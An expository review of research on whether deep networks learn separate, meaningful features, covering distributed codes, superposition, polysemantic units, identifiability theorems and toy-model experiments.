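# Do deep networks learn separate, meaningful features? The evidence on layered feature learning and disentanglement

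## Units, factors and two kinds of hierarchy

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the number of layers and how they connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent, but researchers who looked inside trained image networks found parts that respond to edges, curves, wheels and dog heads. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues noted in *Zoom In* (2020) that foundational accounts of deep learning often describe the whole network as a hierarchy of such detectors. They also noted that many researchers took meaningful detectors almost for granted, while many others thought the known examples were mistaken.

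In the simplest case, each unit in a network would respond to one understandable property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier with one neuron for the colour red and another for dog snouts. Some neurons in the models they studied come close to this ideal. Such neurons seemed to them to be rare in large language models, though some researchers disputed this in the autumn of 2026. At the other extreme, every property is represented by many units, and every unit helps represent many properties.

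### Layers, units and directions

A layer's activity is a list of numbers, each the output of one unit. In an image network, a unit is usually a channel, a detector the network applies at every position in the picture. In a language model, a neuron is a unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the part of the model that processes each position in the text separately.

Each unit computes its output from the layer below by a short recipe. If the lower layer holds the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, then unit j in the next layer outputs

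aⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁h₁ + wⱼ₂h₂ + … + bⱼ).

The unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This cut-off, known as a ReLU, is one of several nonlinear functions that networks use. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The weights determine what the unit detects. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, the weights from an early curve detector to a more refined one are strongly positive at positions that trace out the curve.

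A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The best-known example of a direction comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction.

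A factor is a property of the input that can vary on its own, such as colour, pose or topic. A feature is whatever the network represents as one thing, in one unit or in a pattern over many. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network might discover first. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The circularity matters when asking whether units track single factors, because the definition assumes that they do once the network is large enough.

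### Readable, linear, unit-aligned

People who say that a network "represents" a factor may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the factor is readable, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, can compute it from the layer's activity. Raw pixels meet this standard for anything a person can see in the picture. A stronger claim is that the factor has its own direction, meaning that changing the factor adds a fixed pattern of activity, scaled in proportion to the change, regardless of the other factors' values. The strongest claim is that the factor is unit-aligned, meaning that this pattern involves only one unit.

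A factor can be readable without having a direction. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, and the factor is whether their signs agree. Multiplying the two outputs recovers the factor, but no weighted sum does, because any weighted sum has opposite values for the two cases of agreement, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1).

The gap between having a direction and having a unit is the one that causes most confusion, and two factors suffice to show it. Call them s₁ and s₂, and let a layer without a cut-off hold two units:

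u₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

| Factors present | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| s₂ only | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 0 | 1.41 |

A linear readout recovers both factors exactly, since (u₁ + u₂)/√2 = s₁ and (u₂ − u₁)/√2 = s₂. The factors have separate directions, at right angles to each other, but each unit responds to both factors. If the factors vary independently and by equal amounts, each accounts for half of each unit's variance, so a researcher who examined the units one at a time would find only mediocre detectors. Switching off u₁ would make both readouts return (s₁ + s₂)/2, so it would not remove one factor and spare the other.

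Researchers call a representation disentangled when changing one factor changes only the part of the representation that encodes it. This layer is perfectly disentangled if a direction counts as a part, but not at all disentangled in the strict sense, which requires a single unit for each factor.

Such a rotation need not change what the network computes, because the next layer's weights can undo it. Elhage and colleagues note more generally that applying any invertible linear map to a word embedding, and building the inverse into the weights that follow, gives an identical model with entirely different units. They therefore consider it meaningful to ask about single units only where the architecture has a privileged basis, meaning that something in it makes the units special, such as a cut-off that acts on each unit separately. Channels in image networks and neurons in feed-forward blocks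 have such a basis, while word embeddings and the residual stream (the running total to which each block of a language model adds its output) do not. A privileged basis makes factors more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

### The hope for depth and the case for distributed codes

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave the standard statement of the hope that training would separate the factors that produce the data. In their example, a photograph results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. These interact, so the shadow of one object can be mistaken for the edge of another. Recovering the separate causes would make almost any later task easier. They expected the causes to lie at several levels of abstraction, "hence the need for deep architectures". They also argued that depth is efficient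 because higher features can reuse lower ones, and the number of paths along which they do so can grow exponentially with depth.

The economy argument supports depth more than it supports separation, since a higher layer can reuse a rotated mixture as easily as a clean set of units. The review left open what training objective would bring about disentangling, and whether any special objective was necessary. It did distinguish disentangling from invariance, which is easily confused with it. An invariant feature discards information about, say, lighting, while a disentangled code keeps that information but stores it separately from everything else.

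In the same year, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues stated this hope as a hypothesis in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012): "deeper representations can better disentangle the underlying factors of variation". For example, inverting black and white in an image changes nearly every pixel, but might flip only one unit in a good high-level code. They trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits and on faces, then blended pairs of examples at each depth. When they blended two dissimilar faces as pixels, the result had two overlapping mouths, whereas blending them in the second layer gave one plausible face. Random walks through the second layer also reached more of the classes in the face dataset than walks through the first.

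This is good evidence that depth rearranges the data into a simpler shape. But the blending result isn't evidence about single units, because rotating the layer's axes doesn't change the midpoint between two examples. The authors wrote that it was not clear why, or to what extent "(if any)", deep learning helps with disentangling in general.

An older tradition argued for spreading each concept over many units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted a local code, with one unit for each entity, with a distributed code, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Their main argument was that distributed codes generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the units active for chimpanzees. The pattern for gorillas shares many of those units,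 so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it corrects the weights on the units common to all apes, which restricts the fact to chimpanzees. Distributed codes are also compact. Twenty on-off units can represent twenty things in a local code, but more than a million in a distributed code that allows any combination.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected what he called the conceptual unit hypothesis, which holds that each unit means roughly what a word means. He proposed instead that concepts are complex patterns over many units, and that the meanings of individual units lie below the level of conscious concepts. He developed this as a hypothesis without arguing that it was true, and thought a serious empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away.

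The two traditions conflict less than they seem to, because whether a code is distributed depends on what it is taken to represent. A layer with one unit for colour, one for shape and one for size is distributed with respect to objects, since every object is a pattern over all three units, but unit-aligned with respect to factors. Hinton and his co-authors described each active unit as a "microfeature" of the item, and the units in one of Smolensky's examples stood for fine details of pronunciation that a linguist could name. The generalisation and counting arguments both apply to such a layer. They are reasons not to give each object its own unit, but they leave open whether each factor has one.

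### Parts and kinds

The word "hierarchy" refers to two different structures. In a compositional hierarchy, features of one layer combine features of the layer below, as parts make up wholes. Olah and colleagues traced units for circles back to units for curves, and a car detector back to detectors for wheels and windows. A category hierarchy nests concepts by kind, as "dog" falls under "animal", and a network need not represent these two concepts in different layers. In the scheme of Hinton and colleagues, nested sets of units in the same layer would represent both. One group of units has the same pattern for every ape, and further units distinguish chimpanzees from gorillas, so fewer units encode the more general type.

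Disentangling methods that assume each factor can change alone will have trouble with nested kinds, because any picture that contains a dog also contains an animal. But parts and wholes can vary separately to some degree, since wheels can appear in a picture without a car.

Designers can impose either kind of hierarchy, or it can emerge in training. In convolutional networks, designers impose the outline of a compositional hierarchy. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, the same detector runs at every position, and a pooling step keeps, for example, only the largest response among neighbouring positions. Higher units therefore cover larger areas and tolerate small shifts of the image. However, designers have little control over what information pooling discards, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in their review. The combination of curves into circles emerged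 in training and is not fixed by the architecture. Among category hierarchies, the ape scheme is imposed. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a possible emergent one found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. The resulting features matched the nested categories of the ImageNet picture collection.

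### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units respond to several things that seem unrelated. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They call such a unit polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic unit, which responds to one kind of thing. Polysemantic units make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Whether a unit is called polysemantic also depends partly on the observer, because it may seem to respond to unrelated things until someone recognises the property they share.

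A layer's code uses superposition when it represents more features than the layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer of two units represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own readout is 1 and the other two are −½, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values. If two are active together at that strength, each of their readouts falls to ½. If all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the layer's activity is the same as when none is present. No linear readout can therefore always recover all three values, whereas recovery was exact in the rotated layer with two factors. Superposition works well only if the features seldom occur together. Experiments on small networks have examined when training produces it.

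Superposition is thus one possible cause of polysemantic units, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as a possible cause of some of the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Where superposition occurs, some units must serve several features, because there are more features than units. But polysemantic units do not imply superposition. In the rotated layer, each unit responds to both factors, yet there is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as factors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the same point about codes that do not line up with the neurons. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that chance collisions at random initialisation can produce polysemantic units even when units outnumber features. Superposition also does not require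 each feature to be spread across several neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This layer represents 200 features in 100 dimensions, with each feature in a single neuron.

If a layer has only rotated its factors, a change of axes recovers all of them. A layer in superposition has more features than axes, so recovering them requires a larger dictionary of directions and the assumption that few features are active at once.

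Pictures of a unit's strongest inputs and scores against labelled concepts can show what the unit responds to on the inputs tested. A successful linear probe (a small classifier trained on a layer's activity) shows that some weighted sum of that activity recovers a factor. Learned dictionaries supply candidate directions. Only interventions can show whether the network uses a unit or direction, which is why Cirillo and colleagues treat visualisation as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

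## What theory says training can and cannot separate

Training can separate the factors behind the data only if the data contain enough information to identify them. Unlabelled examples alone do not, unless further assumptions are made. Class labels add information, but the best-known guarantee for classifiers is only that the factors correspond to directions in the network's representation. It does not establish whether individual units match individual factors.

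### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves the central result. If each observation, such as an image, arises from a list z of two or more independent factors, then infinitely many invertible functions f scramble the factors while leaving their distribution exactly the same. Changing any single entry of z changes every entry of f(z) almost everywhere.

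The construction starts with two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1. It first replaces each value with the value at the same percentile of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), so the two factors form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. It then rotates the cloud, which leaves its shape unchanged. Finally, it converts each coordinate back to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows two examples with a rotation of 45 degrees.

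| Old factors | Gaussian values | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |

Only the first old factor differs between the rows, but both new factors do.

The new factors can produce any image that the old factors can, through a process that first unscrambles the new factors. The two accounts predict the same collection of images. A method trained only on images must therefore give the same representation under both, and if that representation is disentangled with respect to one set of factors, it is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help, because the two accounts predict the same images even in an infinite sample.

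If the factors are Gaussian to begin with, the rotation alone is enough. Each new factor is then a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, so each old factor still has its own direction but no longer has its own unit. If the factors are uniform, the scrambling is nonlinear, and the old factors lose their directions too. Statisticians had long known that independence is enough to recover the factors if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them. Images are not linear mixtures of pose, lighting and shape, so this exception does not cover them.

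The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues said that the task may still be possible in practice. Real images would have to have structure that favours one set of factors, and the training method would have to be biased towards the same set. They asked researchers to state which biases they were relying on.

### What 12,000 training runs showed

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods on images by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders. These networks compress an image into a short list of numbers, ten in this study, and reconstruct the image from the list. Each of the six training methods they compared, including the β-VAE, adds a different penalty meant to make the numbers independent. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, on seven sets of images with known factors, and with 50 random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as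 the starting weights. They scored the results on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good setting.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run, but all six measures require the true factors, which are missing in unsupervised learning. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The team also tested whether settings chosen on one dataset worked on another. The chosen settings matched or beat a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and the measure stayed the same, in 59.3% when the dataset changed, and in 54.9%, little better than chance, when both changed.

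The networks encode each image as a small cloud of possible codes and sample from it. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended, but the centres of the clouds, which researchers use as the representation, generally became more correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study with eight datasets and seven measures, reports the same conclusion about seeds and settings.

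Some runs scored well, so the experiments are evidence that the methods are unreliable, not that they cannot work. The images were also simple, and the team fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so a method might have done better at an untested strength.

### What class labels add

A classifier learns from labels as well as images, and the labels show which images belong together. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain assumptions, this extra information is enough to recover the factors up to a linear map.

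They assume that the d factors of an image form a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its members scatter symmetrically around it with probability proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩). Here ⟨v_c, z⟩ is the sum of the factors weighted by the entries of v_c, and κ sets how tightly the class clusters. Different factors must produce different images, and there must be enough classes, spread widely enough, to cover all d dimensions. The network turns an image x into d numbers f(x), and a final linear layer gives each class the score β⟨w_c, f(x)⟩.

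The standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. If all classes are equally common, comparing any two of them, a and c, then gives

β⟨w_c − w_a, f(x)⟩ = κ⟨v_c − v_a, z⟩.

The left side is linear in f(x) and the right side in z. With enough classes, these equations determine f(x) completely, so f(x) = Az for some fixed invertible matrix A. The network has therefore recovered the factors up to the linear map A, however nonlinear the process that formed the image from them.

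The proof cannot determine A, because the final layer can undo any further invertible map and keep the loss the same. Each factor has a direction, given by a column of A, but these directions need not be at right angles or line up with individual units. Both the rotated two-unit layer described earlier and a layer with one unit per factor satisfy the guarantee.

This works even when the labels don't name the factors. Reizinger and colleagues proved a similar result for training in which each image and its altered copies form their own class. These results don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the labels and the assumed shape of the classes supply the information that images alone lack.

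In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear readout of the trained network explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors when the classes clustered very tightly. The team also trained networks to classify objects in artificial images. In one set of 3D scenes, the correlation between a linear readout and the object's true size was 0.21 for raw pixels and 0.99 for a convolutional network. For photographs, linear probes predicted most of the properties marked by human annotators with above-chance accuracy, although some, such as brightness, could also be predicted from pixels or untrained networks.

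The theorem doesn't cover some of these successes. It requires every factor to affect the class probabilities, but an object's class seldom depends on its position in the picture. A network could reach the lowest possible loss while discarding position, yet the trained networks kept it. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why factors are linearly readable.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, accept that training leaves the factors mixed and propose to unmix them afterwards. They assume that a unit that responds only to elephants is easier to interpret than one that responds to elephants and balls. It follows that a linear map makes the average unit harder to interpret unless it only reorders the units. To undo the mixing, they use sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions of which only a few are needed at a time to account for the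 layer's activity. If at most K of N factors are active at once, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as K log(N/K). With a million factors and ten active at a time, that is about 115 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the two halves of this argument. The theorem for classifiers assumes that there are as many dimensions as factors and that the factors lie on a sphere, whereas sparse coding matters most when factors outnumber dimensions and are mostly zero. Even when sparse coding succeeds, it finds the directions but does not align them with individual units.

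### What makes some axes special

A cut-off at zero makes a layer's own axes special. Suppose two units receive the inputs 1 and −1, which the cut-off turns into 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which the cut-off leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Later weights cannot in general compensate for this difference, though they can compensate for reordering the units or rescaling them by positive amounts.

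The training algorithm can also single out axes, even where the architecture does not. In theory, the residual stream of a language model has no privileged basis, but researchers found that it has one in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Adam is a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients. In the summary on the website of Anthropic, the AI company where the three worked, they were confident that neither layer normalisation nor the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause.

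Adam's first step depends on the choice of axes because it moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount, whatever the gradient's size. A gradient along one axis moves one parameter, while the same gradient rotated 45 degrees toward a second axis moves two, making the step about 41% longer. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Caples, a co-author, noted that gradient descent does not prevent features from aligning with the axes, but it treats all directions the same, and a random start is very unlikely to produce alignment by chance. He remained unsure how Adam's updates lead features to align with the axes.

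None of this makes the axes meaningful. The evidence for special coordinates in the residual stream included outlier channels, whose values are unusually large. A coordinate can have large values without tracking any single property of the text. To connect axes with factors, a theory has to explain why the network does better when a unit represents one factor rather than two.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) gave such a reason in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They require that no unit's output be negative and that the layer minimize its energy, the average sum of its squared outputs. Each unit is a weighted sum of independent factors plus a constant, and they fix the layer's total variance so that it cannot reduce energy by setting every output to zero. The constant must be large enough to keep the unit from going negative in the worst case, which for a unit that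 mixes two factors is when both reach their extremes together.

If two factors range from −1 to 1 and each has its own unit, each unit needs a constant of 1, and the squares of the constants add up to 2. In the rotated layer, each unit needs a constant of √2, and the squares add up to 4. The two layers have the same variance, so the unit-aligned layer uses less energy. The proof shows that, for any number of factors, the layer that uses the least energy has at most one factor in each unit. In simulations with small linear networks, Whittington and colleagues obtained units for single factors only when they combined non-negative outputs with penalties on both activity and weights. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity did not produce such units.

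However, a later correction narrowed the result. The proof for networks that must reconstruct their data holds only if each unit is a linear function of the factors, and Whittington and colleagues supplied a counterexample for units with a cut-off. It uses four units, which output the positive and negative parts of the two rotated factors:

max(0, u₁), max(0, −u₁), max(0, u₂) and max(0, −u₂).

No unit needs a constant, because the cut-off already prevents negative values. Every unit responds to both original factors, yet the layer uses half the energy of the best linear one. The same design without the rotation uses the same energy, because a rotation preserves sums of squares, so low energy doesn't favor either design. In this example, the units are mixed even though the cut-off makes the axes special. The case for this mechanism in networks with cut-offs therefore depends on experiments.

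The independence assumption is also stronger than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact condition for linear networks of this kind in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. It depends mostly on which extreme combinations of the factors occur in the data. Suppose the two factors still range from −1 to 1, but their sizes never add up to more than 1, so that the data fill a diamond instead of a square. The rotated layer, which mixes the factors, now needs constants of only 1/√2, whose squares add up to 1, less than the 2 that the unit-aligned layer still needs. In one of the team's tests, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Networks with cut-offs followed the same pattern less sharply. Cutting the corners off the data harmed separation far more than adding a comparable amount of statistical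 dependence while leaving the corners in place.

This affects nested categories, where one corner is always missing because, for example, every dog is an animal. If dogs, other animals and everything else are equally common, the condition fails, and the most efficient linear code mixes the two factors in at least one unit. The linear combination that violates the condition is "animal" minus "dog", which is active for animals other than dogs. A unit that encodes this combination mixes the two named factors but is easy to understand. A network can therefore score low against a list of concepts because its units represent different categories from those on the list.

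Researchers have to measure whether units in trained networks track factors better than random directions do, for example by rotating a trained layer and scoring it again. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and how well the features can be read back, without reference to single units.

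### How depth helps with hierarchical data

The results so far treat the factors as a flat list. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies data with a compositional hierarchy, using an artificial task called the random hierarchy model. To generate an example, a program replaces a class label with a sequence of s high-level features, chosen at random from m sequences valid for that class. It then replaces each feature with s lower-level ones, again choosing among m valid sequences, and continues for L rounds in total. A network must recover the label from the resulting string of s^L symbols. Similarly, several arrangements of eyes, nose and mouth can depict a face, and several arrangements of edges can depict each eye.

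The m sequences that can stand for the same feature are synonyms. The program picks the replacement rules at random once and keeps them fixed. No sequence can stand for two different features, so every string has only one reading.

The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With eight classes, eight synonyms per feature, sequences of length two, and three rounds, there are 8⁸ possible strings, or about 16.8 million. In tests with two rounds, networks with a single hidden layer learned the task only after training on a sizeable fraction of all possible strings. Networks deeper than the hierarchy needed about n_c·m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms per feature, and L is the number of rounds. For the three-round example, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096.

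Deep networks can learn from so few examples because the low-level symbols are weakly correlated with the class. Synonyms represent the same feature, so at a given position they have the same correlation with each class. Sequences that are not synonyms usually have different correlations, because the rules are random. A network can therefore use these correlations to group synonyms before it learns the higher levels. If each level has v features, the relative size of the differences in correlation is about (m^L/mv)^−½, and the sampling noise in P training examples is about (P/n_c·m·v)^−½. The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L, which matches the number of examples that the trained networks needed.

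Deep networks need more than depth to learn this hierarchy. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between symbols and classes, deep convolutional networks whose structure matched the hierarchy mostly stayed near chance, even after training on more than 90% of all strings. Deep networks also lost their advantage in a training regime that barely changes their hidden features. However, deep fully connected networks, which have no built-in local patches, did about as well as convolutional ones. A network can therefore discover the hierarchy in training if it has enough layers and the data contain correlations between symbols and classes.

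To see what the layers had learned, the team swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed, relative to how much it differed between two unrelated inputs. The second layer and all later ones stopped reacting to swaps among the lowest-level synonyms, the third and later ones to swaps one level up, and so on. All layers acquired these invariances at about the same training set size, which was also when the network began to classify new strings correctly.

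This is strong evidence that a deep network can mirror the hierarchy of its data, but it does not imply that the higher-level features have separate units. The team measured distances between whole patterns of activity, and rotating a layer's axes leaves these distances unchanged. The result also concerns invariance rather than disentangling.

A calculation in the same paper shows that a layer can learn its level of the hierarchy and still have a distributed code. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed one step of gradient descent in a network with one hidden layer, a single short sequence as input, and random, fixed output weights. With enough data, each hidden unit changes its response by the same amount for all synonyms of a feature, so the layer becomes invariant to swapping them. The size of the change is a weighted sum of how often the sequence accompanies each class, with random weights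 that differ between units. Each unit therefore responds to many features to varying degrees, and each feature is spread over the whole layer. One step in a simplified network is far from full training, which might later make the units more selective.

Depth may help units specialise in a less direct way. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers, under their non-negativity and energy constraints, on inputs that were a curved function of six independent factors. The early layers stayed mixed, while units in the later layers learned to respond to single factors. They argue that the early layers must first undo the curvature, and that the pressure towards one factor per unit takes effect only once a layer's activity is roughly linear in the factors.

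## Small networks whose true factors are known

The guarantee for classifiers assumes that a layer has as many dimensions as there are factors. Elhage and colleagues studied what a small network learns when a layer has fewer dimensions than factors. They made artificial data from a fixed list of features so they could compare what the network learned with that list.

### Storing more features than dimensions

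Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Because the same matrix stores the features and reads them back, the output for feature i is

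x′ᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The term with j = i carries the feature, and the other terms are interference from features whose directions overlap with its own. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the cut-off at the output, it always stored only the five most important features. With the cut-off, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions.

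The case of two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h stands for the first feature and a negative h for the second. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. For equally important features and a shared code without a bias, the expected loss is p²/3, where p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. Dropping a feature and always outputting its average gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4.

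| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing becomes the better choice once p falls below 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.16, because a clash also damages the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and found that the best code switches abruptly from one arrangement to the other, which they called a phase change.

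This requires the cut-off. Shi and colleagues note that when two sparse features share one dimension, any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a cut-off, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, training placed the features' directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table shows the outputs when only feature 1 is active, at strength 1.

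| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the cut-off | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| With a bias of −0.31 as well | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off removes the negative interference with no drawback. A negative bias removes the positive interference but also lowers the correct output. Longer direction vectors can make up for that loss. With vectors of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength gives 1 and its neighbours give 0, but a feature at half strength gives 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

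The code fails when features that are not neighbours occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength and there is no bias, the network outputs only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. But when each feature is active in 5% of inputs, two or more of the five are active together in only 2.3% of inputs, so these errors add little to the average loss.

In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features again formed regular shapes. Many were arranged in opposite pairs, with half a dimension per feature, and others in triangles or pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their model.

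They also varied which features occur together. This is closer to real data, where fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same picture. Training put correlated features at right angles when there was room, and otherwise placed them close together. When there was too little room even for that, the network merged two correlated features into one direction that represented their sum, and discarded their difference. A network can therefore have a clean direction that matches neither of the two true factors.

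These results are not about single units, because this model's hidden layer has no cut-off that would make its axes special. The model performs equally well however the pentagon is rotated, and at most angles both hidden units respond to all five features.

### When single units come out clean

To study units, Elhage and colleagues added a cut-off to the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx). They trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five hidden units at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues describe these solutions:

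| How often each feature is active | Units with one feature | Units that share features |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% of inputs or more | 5 | none |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 units for 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 units for 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 units for 6 features |

All five units represented a single feature each only when the features were common, and the network then left out half of the features. As features became rarer, the network represented more of them, and more of its units became polysemantic, meaning that they responded to more than one feature.

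A weakness of this model, as its designers pointed out, is that the hidden cut-off does nothing useful for the task. If the hidden units have biases, training makes the biases positive so that the cut-off never acts. The designers therefore switched to a task that needs the cut-off, outputting the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one feature needs two units. A network with three features and six units learned exactly this solution.

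With 100 features and 40 units, the outcome again depended on sparsity. Each unit represented a single feature when features were common, but many units represented several when features were rarer. Even then, the units for the most important features tended to represent only one. Many units had one large weight for a main feature and small weights for others. Such a unit's strongest responses nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker responses come from several. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that produced the strongest responses would think the unit represented a single feature. Elhage and colleagues noted that neurons in language models often behave this way.

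Whether hidden units each represent a single feature can depend on how the network is initialized, as well as on sparsity and the number of units. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting the hidden units with a negative bias made a large fraction of them monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer units than features. Two networks can thus do a task equally well while one has many more monosemantic units.

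### Polysemantic units by chance

The starting weights can also make units mixed, even when there are enough units for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their network also compresses and restores a list of n features, but it has at least as many hidden units as features (m ≥ n) and a penalty on total hidden-layer activity.

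At the start, random weights connect every feature weakly to every unit. Training strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to its current size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single unit.

In a layer of m units, two given features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, and training removes the weaker one from the unit. If the signs are opposite, the cut-off at the output removes the interference, and both features stay. The unit's value might then rise for dogs and fall for aeroplanes. The loss is as low as it would be with separate units, so lowering it doesn't require separating the features.

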